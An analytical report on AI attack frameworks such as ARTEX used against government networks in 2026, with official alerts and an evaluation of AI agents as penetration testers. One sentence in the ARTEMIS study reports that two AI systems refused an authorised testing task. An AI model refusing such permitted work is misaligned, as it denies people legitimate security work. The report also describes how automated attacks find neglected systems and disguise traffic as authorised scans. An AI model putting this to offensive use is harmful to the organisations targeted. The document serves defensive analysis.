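In its second forecast, from May 2025, the NCSC expected that by 2027 skilled attackers would automate rapid changes to their malware to avoid detection. The Russian-aligned group did this within about a year. The state cases up to mid-2026 also fit the NCSC's judgement that skilled people would have to stay involved. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports that Microsoft also found in March 2026 that human operators still made the key decisions. In the state campaigns that Anthropic described in most detail, people chose the targets.

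The agency predicted less accurately who would benefit. It expected only highly capable states to realise AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. The Changsha students and the operator in Mexico had far fewer resources than a state, yet the students' agents found possible zero-days and the operator got into nine government bodies. Neither case shows an ability to stay hidden in a well-defended network for years, as Volt Typhoon did. But less skilled attackers can still take a county's records through an unpatched login server, and since August 2026 frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn have made much of this automation available to people who could not have built it themselves.

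## AI attack frameworks used against governments since August 2026

ARTEX came out in the summer of 2026, and by the autumn attackers were using it against governments in several countries.

### How ARTEX spread

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on a public code-sharing site. The FBI dates the release to July 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August and identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The FBI knows of attacks with ARTEX from August onwards, so intruders started using it within two months of its release, and perhaps within days.

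The developer intended ARTEX for authorised tests, but attackers probably didn't need to change it much, because testers and intruders give it the same kind of instruction.

On 8 October, after reports of attacks, the developer withdrew the code and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. By then people had copied the project more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). In November the FBI found that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still circulating. It also cited researchers who had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible from the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses any panel behind a firewall, so it only roughly indicates how many people run ARTEX. It does not measure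 how many networks they have broken into.

Most of the attackers' installations that analysts examined ran on Chinese models, mainly cheap ones from DeepSeek. Vetting their own customers gives American companies little control over who uses those models.

Removing every copy of ARTEX would still have left other attack frameworks in use. Of the servers that the Canadian Centre linked to AI-enabled attack tools worldwide, about 46% were running ARTEX, 28% CyberStrikeAI and 14% PentAGI. Another framework, Cairn, appears in some of the autumn's espionage cases. Martin reports the NCSC's view that "different tools come and go" and that defenders should pay attention to what the tools have in common.

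### Four warnings in three weeks

The FBI issued the first of the American alerts on 13 November, warning that people with very little technical skill could now run several complex intrusions at once. It listed finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare among the targets. ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services. For example, a county might guard its tax database closely but neglect the website where road contractors submit invoices. If that website connects to the main network, an intruder can use it to get in.

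The FBI also described ARTEX as noisy. It sends so many requests that security software may well raise an alert, but the intruder may finish before anyone responds.

In its original alert, the FBI wrote that a compromise of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' computers, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In the revised version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried on 19 November, the attackers had only attempted to sign in to those systems. Articles based on the first version may overstate the damage.

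The NCSC followed on 24 November with *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency reported the rise in attacks since September and said the frameworks are faster and cheaper than a person working without them, search more thoroughly, and adjust at once when an attempt fails. It agreed with the FBI that the frameworks are noisy and said this helps defenders, but that the advantage could disappear if developers of later frameworks prioritise stealth.

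CISA's alert of 30 November is the main official evidence about American states and localities. The agency said it had "observed and responded to" the incidents, which is stronger evidence than a warning about possible attacks. It advised network owners to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, but it named no victims and no country. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. CISA also did not say how many of the incidents were successful break-ins, and an incident can be anything from a suspicious login to the theft of a whole database.

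The last of the four, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), came out on 5 December. Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that it widened the November warning from one tool to all tools of that class. The FBI said that since at least October attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The FBI added that some attackers label their traffic as an authorised scan.

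In December, the FBI said that AI-driven attacks quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain administrator control. It therefore advised owners to fix the weaknesses on the way to their most important systems instead of working down a list sorted by severity. It also recommended that networks automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate infected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. The FBI recommended automated testing because an occasional test measures only how well a network withstands attackers who work at human speed. This advice clearly supports frequent testing, but its support for testing with AI is less clear, since "automated testing" would also cover older software like that in the NSA's programme.

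### Canada and the three-hour figure

Canada's government has disclosed more than most about an attack on its own networks. On 29 September its Centre for Cyber Security warned of suspicious activity against public websites, including the government's, and suspected that AI agents were behind some of it. On 30 November the government's Office of the Chief Information Officer said it had detected intruders on its networks in recent weeks who appeared to be using AI. According to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026), the office planned to take some public pages offline if necessary while it installed patches.

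The next day Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that the attack had compromised data, according to AFP's *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Canada Warns of Service Shutdowns After Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) identifies one breached system as NEXCOL, which handles export permits. Such a system could interest a foreign intelligence service, but it may also just have been easy to break into. The Canadian Centre had earlier detected ARTEX servers targeting Canadian organisations in many sectors, and had not attributed the activity to anyone. It stressed that the targeted organisations had not necessarily been breached.

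Canadian officials also described incidents in which an attacker gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target, Greig reports. Privileged access usually means administrator rights, which let an intruder create accounts and open other people's files. An attack that fast could start after staff leave for the evening and succeed before they return.

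The three-hour figure appears in several official and company accounts, but these may all describe the same intrusions, so they do not independently confirm it. Microsoft reported the figure in October for a group it calls Storm-0940, which was also behind the ConnectWise compromise. The FBI used it in November, citing the same source for the figure as for ConnectWise. The Canadian advisory also discusses Storm-0940.

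The three-hour figure also describes fast, successful attacks. Microsoft found that most of Storm-0940's attempts had failed, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. An attack that takes three hours can still involve people. The Canadian Centre judged in November that attackers still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the work in between.

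### Evidence that states use the frameworks

Storm-0940 is the best-documented state-aligned group to use ARTEX against governments. Microsoft has traced the group's activity back to 2021 and considers it aligned with the Chinese government. Greig reports that the group has used ARTEX since September to break into organisations in government, aerospace, defence, finance and energy. Once inside, it collected passwords and tried to gain more rights so that it could reach more data. Microsoft did not name the governments, but it described successful breaches.

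Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) listed six groups that had used the framework. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state-backed groups, according to *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026). Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The other two were Storm-0940 and Storm-3358; Microsoft uses "Storm" for groups it has not fully identified. All six used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, such as reconnaissance and attacks on passwords and web applications.

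Salt Typhoon is the most surprising name on Microsoft's list. American agencies blame it for breaking into at least nine telephone companies, in an operation that became public in 2024 and depended on staying unnoticed. Hultquist and Fabian thought noisy agents would appeal less to such spies. Perhaps Salt Typhoon uses ARTEX only to find a way in and then works quietly by hand, or perhaps it accepts losing some targets because it can try so many. The list does not show which explanation is right, or whether the groups on it used ARTEX against governments.

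The security company CrowdStrike described a larger campaign. In October a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a commercial model to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days (Sabin, 2026, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*). The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and American defence companies and think tanks. The count again includes failed attacks as well as successful ones. Security companies give the same hackers different names, so Vapor Panda may overlap with one of the groups on Microsoft's list.

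There is less evidence about Cairn. Google saw attackers use it in intrusions at American aerospace companies, and judged it effective at taking an attack from a target's internet address to the attacker's final objective. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Google's research also covered Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. The choice of target alone does not establish that a state was responsible for the aerospace intrusions, although aerospace secrets are a common target of state espionage.

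Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several universities in Asia, and had possibly discovered a zero-day while doing so. That description does not tie the hackers to the state, and some of the other Chinese-linked activity Amazon found looks much more like crime than espionage. Groups used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then used those keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

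### The reported breaches at the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department

On 24 November *The New York Times* and the trade publication Nextgov reported that hackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite images), and the office that oversees the US spy agencies. On 4 December the *Times* reported that officials suspected China. IANS's detailed summary, *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), reports that unnamed US officials had become "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China broke into the Agriculture Department, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use.

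IANS describes the spy agencies' system as unclassified. Analysts use it to study open-source intelligence, such as news reports and public websites. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), wrote of "sensitive networks" used by the CIA and FBI. The two descriptions are compatible, because an unclassified system can still contain sensitive material. For example, a foreign government could learn what interests CIA analysts from a record of what they have been reading. But neither account supports the claim that hackers used ARTEX to enter a classified network.

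The National Crime Information Center matters to local government as well, because police across the country use the database to check for arrest warrants, missing people and stolen cars. Someone who could read it might learn whether the police were looking for them, and altering it might do more harm. The published accounts do not mention the hackers reading or altering the database.

Officials have confirmed much less than the headlines suggest. The Agriculture Department has reported a security incident, and Greig lists the CIA and FBI among the bodies that disclosed breaches. By the evening of 4 December, none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. The CIA declined to comment to the *Times*, the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not respond, and CISA declined to comment to Reuters. The *Times* reported that it was unclear how serious the breaches were and whether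 they went beyond opportunistic probing, in which hackers try many systems and enter any that are open.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing opposed "the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes" and the use of cybersecurity to smear China. He called for countries to jointly write new rules on AI and cybersecurity. China routinely denies such accusations, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

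ARTEX's Chinese origin is also weak evidence, because anyone could download it, including criminals in Europe or another country's spies. The officials must have had some other reason to become more confident, perhaps the servers the hackers used or the data they looked for, but they have not published it. Their suspicion is plausible, since Microsoft and CrowdStrike found Chinese groups using ARTEX against governments in the same months, but outsiders cannot check it yet.

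### Attacks and outages in "Black October"

Security professionals began to call the period "Black October", a label that now covers events with little in common. Some were state espionage or theft, and others involved no attack. The table sorts the main events by what investigators have published.

| Event | Published attribution | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940's breaches, including governments | Aligned with the Chinese state (Microsoft) | ARTEX |
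| Vapor Panda's campaign in 14 countries | China-linked (CrowdStrike) | ARTEX with two or more models |
| CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems | China-linked hackers suspected by unnamed officials | ARTEX, according to press reports |
| Attacks on South Korean financial institutions | Financially motivated attackers (FBI) | ARTEX |
| Intrusion into Canadian government networks | None | Attackers appeared to use AI tools |
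| State and local incidents in CISA's alert | None | Agentic frameworks |
| Theft of about $6 billion from the exchange Binance | North Korean hackers | Probably automation to move the money afterwards |
| Tampering with European supermarket refrigerators | Some suspect Russia or Iran | No clear evidence |
| European government websites offline over PHP flaws | No attack | Researchers had used AI to find the flaws |
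| Most of the November outages at Microsoft and US agencies | No attack | None; officials blamed technical faults |

The first two rows are the best-supported cases of state use, but they still depend on companies' judgements, which outsiders cannot fully verify. The South Korean attacks, in which thieves copied personal information about some 67,000 people, are the clearest criminal case. The incidents at American states and counties remain unattributed.

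After researchers used AI to find old, serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, European governments took websites offline as a precaution against attacks. Citizens lost access to services for a time, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of an attack.

The timing of breaches has also misled people. Greig lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice and the federal courts among those that disclosed breaches in autumn 2026. A breach in November 2026 might involve an AI agent, a stolen password that someone typed in by hand, or both. The Record reported on 20 November that a "cyber incident" had hit the West Virginia Legislature's IT systems, but that term does not indicate whether someone broke in.

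### Why old weaknesses produced more incidents

CISA and the NCSC found that attackers were using familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but both warned that the danger had increased seriously.

If 1,000 counties each have a supplier website and 20 of the sites still have a default password, a small group of hackers checking by hand might get through 50 sites in a month and would expect to find one of the 20. With agents, the same group might check all 1,000 and find all 20. The number of break-ins would rise twentyfold even though no county had become less secure and nobody had invented a new technique. The group would also fail at 980 sites, which fits Microsoft's finding that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed.

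Previously, 19 of the careless counties had escaped attack only because nobody had got round to them. This is why Horne blamed the rise in incidents on weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, who tried ARTEX, told Axios that it did the work of a human penetration tester, but faster and on a larger scale than any person could. ARTEX still needs a weakness to exploit.

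The speed of an attack also affects whether defenders notice it in time. Google reported that one China-linked group using an automated testing tool had gained deep access to a network in as little as 15 minutes. A county has several chances to notice an intruder who needs days to get from initial access to administrator rights, but it may have none if that takes 15 minutes at two in the morning.

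The possible zero-day at the Asian universities is the main exception to the agencies' finding. If Amazon is right, attackers used a framework to discover a flaw for which no patch existed. This doesn't necessarily contradict CISA, because an unknown flaw can still result from a familiar kind of mistake, such as failing to check who is making a request.

CISA and the NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and these frameworks are noisy. An attacker with a new exploit and a quieter agent would be less likely to appear in their figures. The statements are therefore good evidence about the attacks governments were dealing with in November, but weaker evidence about what the most careful states were doing.

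### Data that would measure the change

Public data on the scale of these attacks is poor. Companies that investigate break-ins told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Those figures cover all breaches, with or without AI, but only at organisations that called those companies. CISA reported "numerous" incidents, which could mean a dozen or several hundred.

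CISA could publish a monthly count of incidents at federal, state and local bodies, going back to before ARTEX's release, and include the number in which investigators found signs of an AI attack framework. Separate counts of attempts and break-ins would help, because a rise in attempts can exaggerate the damage and a falling success rate can hide it. If attempts rose tenfold and break-ins doubled, the success rate would fall by 80%, but agencies would still have twice as many intrusions to deal with.

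The typical speed of an attack matters more than the record. Investigators could measure the median time from first contact to administrator rights in the same way before and after attackers began using the frameworks. Microsoft may already be able to do this for Storm-0940, which was active for about five years before it adopted ARTEX. Comparing the group with its own past would be fairer than comparing it with other hackers, who may differ in skill or choose easier targets.

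The agencies could test the claim that only speed and scale are new by publishing how old each flaw was when it was exploited and whether a patch existed at the time. The claim would need revising if attackers increasingly used flaws before they were disclosed or within a day or two afterward.

Counts of AI-driven attacks also depend on how investigators recognise them. The FBI said in its December notice that ARTEX can leave its name in file names and traffic labels, but warned that some attackers already change those labels. A count based on such traces could therefore fall while the use of agents rises.

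## How well AI performs as a penetration tester

The attacks of autumn 2026 show that AI can break into poorly protected networks. They don't show that it makes a good penetration tester, because a tester should find most of the ways into a network and report them accurately, while an intruder needs only one. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave AI and people the same task, or checked what the AI reported.

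### Ten professionals and an AI on one university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to test the computer science networks of a large research university. The university already scanned the roughly 8,000 machines on these networks every month for known flaws. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS (unrelated to ARTEX).

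In ARTEMIS, a supervising model plans the test and assigns jobs to other agents, up to eight of which worked at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran two versions. One used only GPT-5 and cost about $18 an hour. The other used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and cost $59 an hour. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours, to match the time the professionals had.

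Each finding earned points for how hard it was to discover and exploit, plus one to eight points for how serious it was. Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a few points. Rewarding difficulty differs from ordinary penetration testing, which prioritizes easy weaknesses because attackers are most likely to use them.

| Tester | Rank out of 15 | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
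| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The unusual scoring had little effect on ARTEMIS's ranking. The mixed version would also have come second on the seriousness of its findings alone, and third on the number of valid findings. The software around the model had a larger effect. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran inside Codex, a general coding agent. Three other AI systems found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled during reconnaissance.

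The version of the AI that came second in the study cost about $60 an hour, the researchers' figure for a professional's pay. A version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and five of its 11 reports were wrong. The study's abstract mentions both the second place and the $18 price, so a reader could easily assume they refer to the same version.

### What ARTEMIS missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS missed it because it worked through text commands and could not easily use a page designed for a mouse and screen. It reported some minor configuration errors on the same page and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to keep working on a weakness to see how far they could exploit it.

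The same limitation caused some of the false reports. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords had worked on some systems, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed.

Six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web interface. An older server had the same flaw, but they gave up on it because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they worked through text rather than a browser. Government networks contain many such old machines, so an agent may notice some that human testers skip.

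The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS had the skill to find flaws it had missed. They chose four that people had found and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found each of the four at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore recognising which leads were worth following, and a human tester could help by pointing it at the right machine.

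The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The test was also shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks, and ten people are too few to draw firm conclusions about professionals in general. OpenAI had given the researchers an unrestricted gift, although its own agent did not do well.

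The models in the study date from 2025, and much better ones have replaced them, so the study's results are a poor guide to how many flaws an agent would find today. They are more useful for showing what to measure, particularly false reports and differences between testers.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best record of how fast the models have improved comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours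 to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's multi-step test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

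| Model | Exercise | Results published | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December 2026 | None |
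| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts in each set, a model that succeeds half the time could easily score three in one set and six in another, so chance may explain some of the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported a score of two out of ten for GPT-5.5, before AISI published the figure of three.

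AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. An attempt that used them all would cost $230 at the average rate in AISI's December tests, about $2.30 per million, although Mythos Preview was a more expensive model. With three successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost about $770. Twenty hours of a professional's time would cost $1,200 at Lin and colleagues' rate of $60 an hour.

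The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, which has no defenders and lacks common security tools, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. Many county governments could be similarly small and weakly defended.

Cooling Tower is AISI's range for industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machines. The newer version completed the range three times in May, which suggests that such equipment is not a barrier in itself. But these successes were all in one undefended simulation, and a real water plant may have decades-old controllers that work in ways only its own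 engineers understand.

AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks, each of which tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It estimates how long each task would take an expert and finds the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models now complete nearly all of them, so these tasks can no longer show how much better the newest models are.

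### Zero Energy and the "major step change"

NCSC's 1 December warning about a "major step change" in AI's offensive abilities followed from AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and NCSC helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a route that AISI had planted for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger protections and no planted route.

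Two OpenAI models broke into AISI's test network every time they completed a run. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI gave the models only a goal, to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. AISI saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

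AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. Some coverage contrasted this run with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI published no time for a human expert on Zero Energy.

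A setup error also helped the models. AISI had meant them to start outside the protected part of the network, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems without breaking in first, though they still had no passwords. This makes the result weaker evidence that AI can get past a well-protected perimeter. The error also illustrates why people commission penetration tests, since a serious misconfiguration remained after specialists had spent five months on the network and NCSC had reviewed the design.

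Some of the other limits matter more for attacks than for penetration testing. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same performance, though a government red team with vetted access might come closer. Nobody was watching the network or responding, so the test is a poor guide to whether a spy could stay hidden. Staying hidden matters less in a penetration test that the staff know about.

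The bigger problem for governments is that Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten systems that build up in a network over 20 years. Zorz also reports that AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and had installed no updates from September 2026 or later. A real state network would have more weaknesses, but an agent would have far more to search through. AISI plans to test the next version from one starting point outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the setup error helped.

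KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes NCSC's warning that the test is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into the networks of some British organisations, especially organisations that do not meet basic security standards. It expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027, and said that organisations should probably redo any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

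### Searching source code and testing a running system

The largest public test of AI on source code was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them without human help. DARPA had planted 63 flaws in the code. Together the systems found 54 and repaired 43, though no single system found all 54. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted and wrote patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average, but some tasks could contain no flaw, so this is not the cost per flaw found.

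Planting flaws lets the organisers measure what the systems miss. DARPA knew of nine flaws, out of the 63 it planted, that no team had found. At the university, nobody knew how many weaknesses the network contained, so Lin and colleagues could count only what testers found. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those programmers create by accident.

A model that is good at finding flaws in source code may not be good at testing a network. By reading the code, it can find a mistake in a part of the program that nobody has used for years, but it usually can't tell whether a county has installed the program, left the default password in place or put the server behind a firewall. An agent that tests a running system encounters these conditions, but it can test only what it reaches, so it may miss a flaw behind a login page if it never gets past the login.

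*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI used AI models to test the security of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Staff worked on a copy of the platform that contained no real data, and assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. They had models read the source code, sent an agent to probe the copy on its own, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each of its actions.

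Having the model read the code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit because of a protection elsewhere. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most staff time.

Both methods of testing the running copy found a configuration error that let an ordinary user access other people's data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found all five steps using less than £150 of tokens. The entire exercise cost less than £1,000, excluding staff.

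Testing the running copy also showed AISI how well alert systems detected the agent, which it could not have learned from the source code. A basic commercial system flagged nothing the agent did, while a more advanced one flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour.

AISI's test is the closest published case to the tests that supporters want, because a government body used AI to attack a faithful copy of its own system and fixed what it found. But AISI employs some of the country's best specialists in AI and security, and its platform is modern. A school district could buy the same tokens for £1,000 but might have nobody able to judge the results.

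### The cost of a valid finding

Lin and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of human and AI costs. Their ten professionals submitted 71 reports, 69 of them valid, for an average of 6.9 valid findings per person. At $60 an hour, ten hours of one professional's work cost $600, or $87 per valid finding. Ten hours of the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $182 and produced six valid findings, or $30 per finding. The mixed version produced nine valid findings at $66 each.

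These figures exclude the cost of checking the reports. We assume this takes an analyst on the same pay one hour per report, whether a person or an agent submitted it. The study also had someone watch the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and the last column adds ten hours of that work at the same rate.

| Tester | Testing alone | With checking | With checking and a full-time watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
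| Average professional | $87 | $149 | No watcher |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $30 | $140 | $240 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $66 | $139 | $206 |

Checking the AI's reports removes nearly all of its cost advantage. The GPT-5 version loses the most, because the analyst spends five of the 11 hours on false reports. Paying someone to watch the AI then makes both versions more expensive than the professional. If one person could supervise five agents at once, the totals would be about $160 and $152, roughly the same as for the professional.

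The result depends heavily on how long it takes to check each report. At 15 minutes per report and with no watcher, a valid finding would cost $58 from the GPT-5 version, $84 from the mixed version and $102 from a professional. A government that wants cheap AI testing should therefore look for a system that submits few false reports and includes enough evidence for staff to check each report quickly, which would help much more than a lower token price.

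The comparison is unfair to AI because a county would pay a testing firm well over $60 an hour, to cover the firm's offices, insurance and profit as well as the tester's salary. It may also be unfair to people, because the scoring encouraged them to spend time on difficult flaws when they could have reported more easy ones, and because one finding that gives access to the payroll system is worth more than ten that reveal a server's version number.

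### Coverage, false alarms and consistency

The ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities on the university's network. The best tester found 13, about a quarter, and most of the others appeared in only one or two people's results. The network probably contained more. So a government that pays for one short test a year can expect even an excellent tester to miss most of the weaknesses that other good testers would find.

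ARTEMIS's coverage was no better. The mixed version made nine valid findings, fewer than the best professional, but all ten professionals had missed at least one of them, on the old server. This supports adding an agent to human tests more than it supports replacing the testers. Newer models would surely find more than ARTEMIS did in 2025, but AISI's network exercises do not measure how much more, because a model passes The Last Ones or Zero Energy by reaching one goal, even if it misses many other ways in.

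People still had the clearest advantage in avoiding false reports. Two of the professionals' 71 reports were wrong, or about 3%, compared with 18% for the mixed version of ARTEMIS and 45% for the GPT-5 version. An agent that has to demonstrate each break-in before reporting it should do better, since a file it has copied is hard to dispute. This fits AISI's experience, where probing the running copy gave more conclusive results than reading the code.

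Consistency has improved the most. In April, the best model finished The Last Ones in fewer than a third of its attempts. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a harder network. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of doing equally well. But the owner of a network like AISI's could reasonably expect such a model to reach the goal at least once in two or three runs.

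It is less clear whether repeated runs find the same weaknesses. If three runs of an agent find three different routes, more runs are worth paying for, but if they all find the same route, more runs add little until someone has closed it. Results also change when a developer updates a model. One version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, and a later version with the same name completed it. A state would need to test an agent again after an update, because the new version may find more weaknesses or do something on the network that the old one never tried.

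### A trial on government networks

A state could answer most of these questions with a trial on 12 of its own networks. Several should differ from AISI's, such as those of a county with old servers and a school district with hardly any technical staff. The state would need each owner's written consent and would at first leave out emergency call centres and industrial controls.

Three kinds of tester would work on each network during the same two weeks: a human team, an agent that a person supervises but does not direct, and a human team that uses the agent. They would have equal time and the same starting access, and would not see each other's results. The organisers would also have to keep them from accidentally using each other's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress another model had already made on the same system,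 which saved time and money. In a trial, that would give one tester credit for another's discovery. If a tester found a dangerous flaw, the network's owner would fix it at once and the organisers would record when, so that nobody lost points for missing one that had already been fixed.

To measure what everyone missed, the organisers could hide harmless weaknesses beforehand, such as a dummy account with a weak password that opens only an empty folder. Specialists would then check every report without knowing who had written it, and record how long each check took. The organisers should also have the agent repeat its test several times from the same starting point on at least a few of the networks, to see whether it reports the same weaknesses.

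On half of the networks, only senior managers would know about the trial, so the state would learn how often its staff notice an agent and how quickly they respond. RAND recommends that tests of AI include active defenders, and AISI plans to include them in its own ranges. As in other covert tests, someone who knows about the trial would have to be ready to step in.

If each network had about 15 serious weaknesses, the trial would cover 180. That would be enough to distinguish an agent that finds 75% of them from a human team that finds 60%, but not from a team that finds 70%. If the agent found nearly everything the human team did and took less staff time in total, the state could use it for routine tests and save its human testers for the most important systems. If the two found mostly different weaknesses, the state should pay for both. If checking false reports took up most of the staff's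 time, the state could use the agent only to confirm that repairs had worked until a better version was available.

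## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

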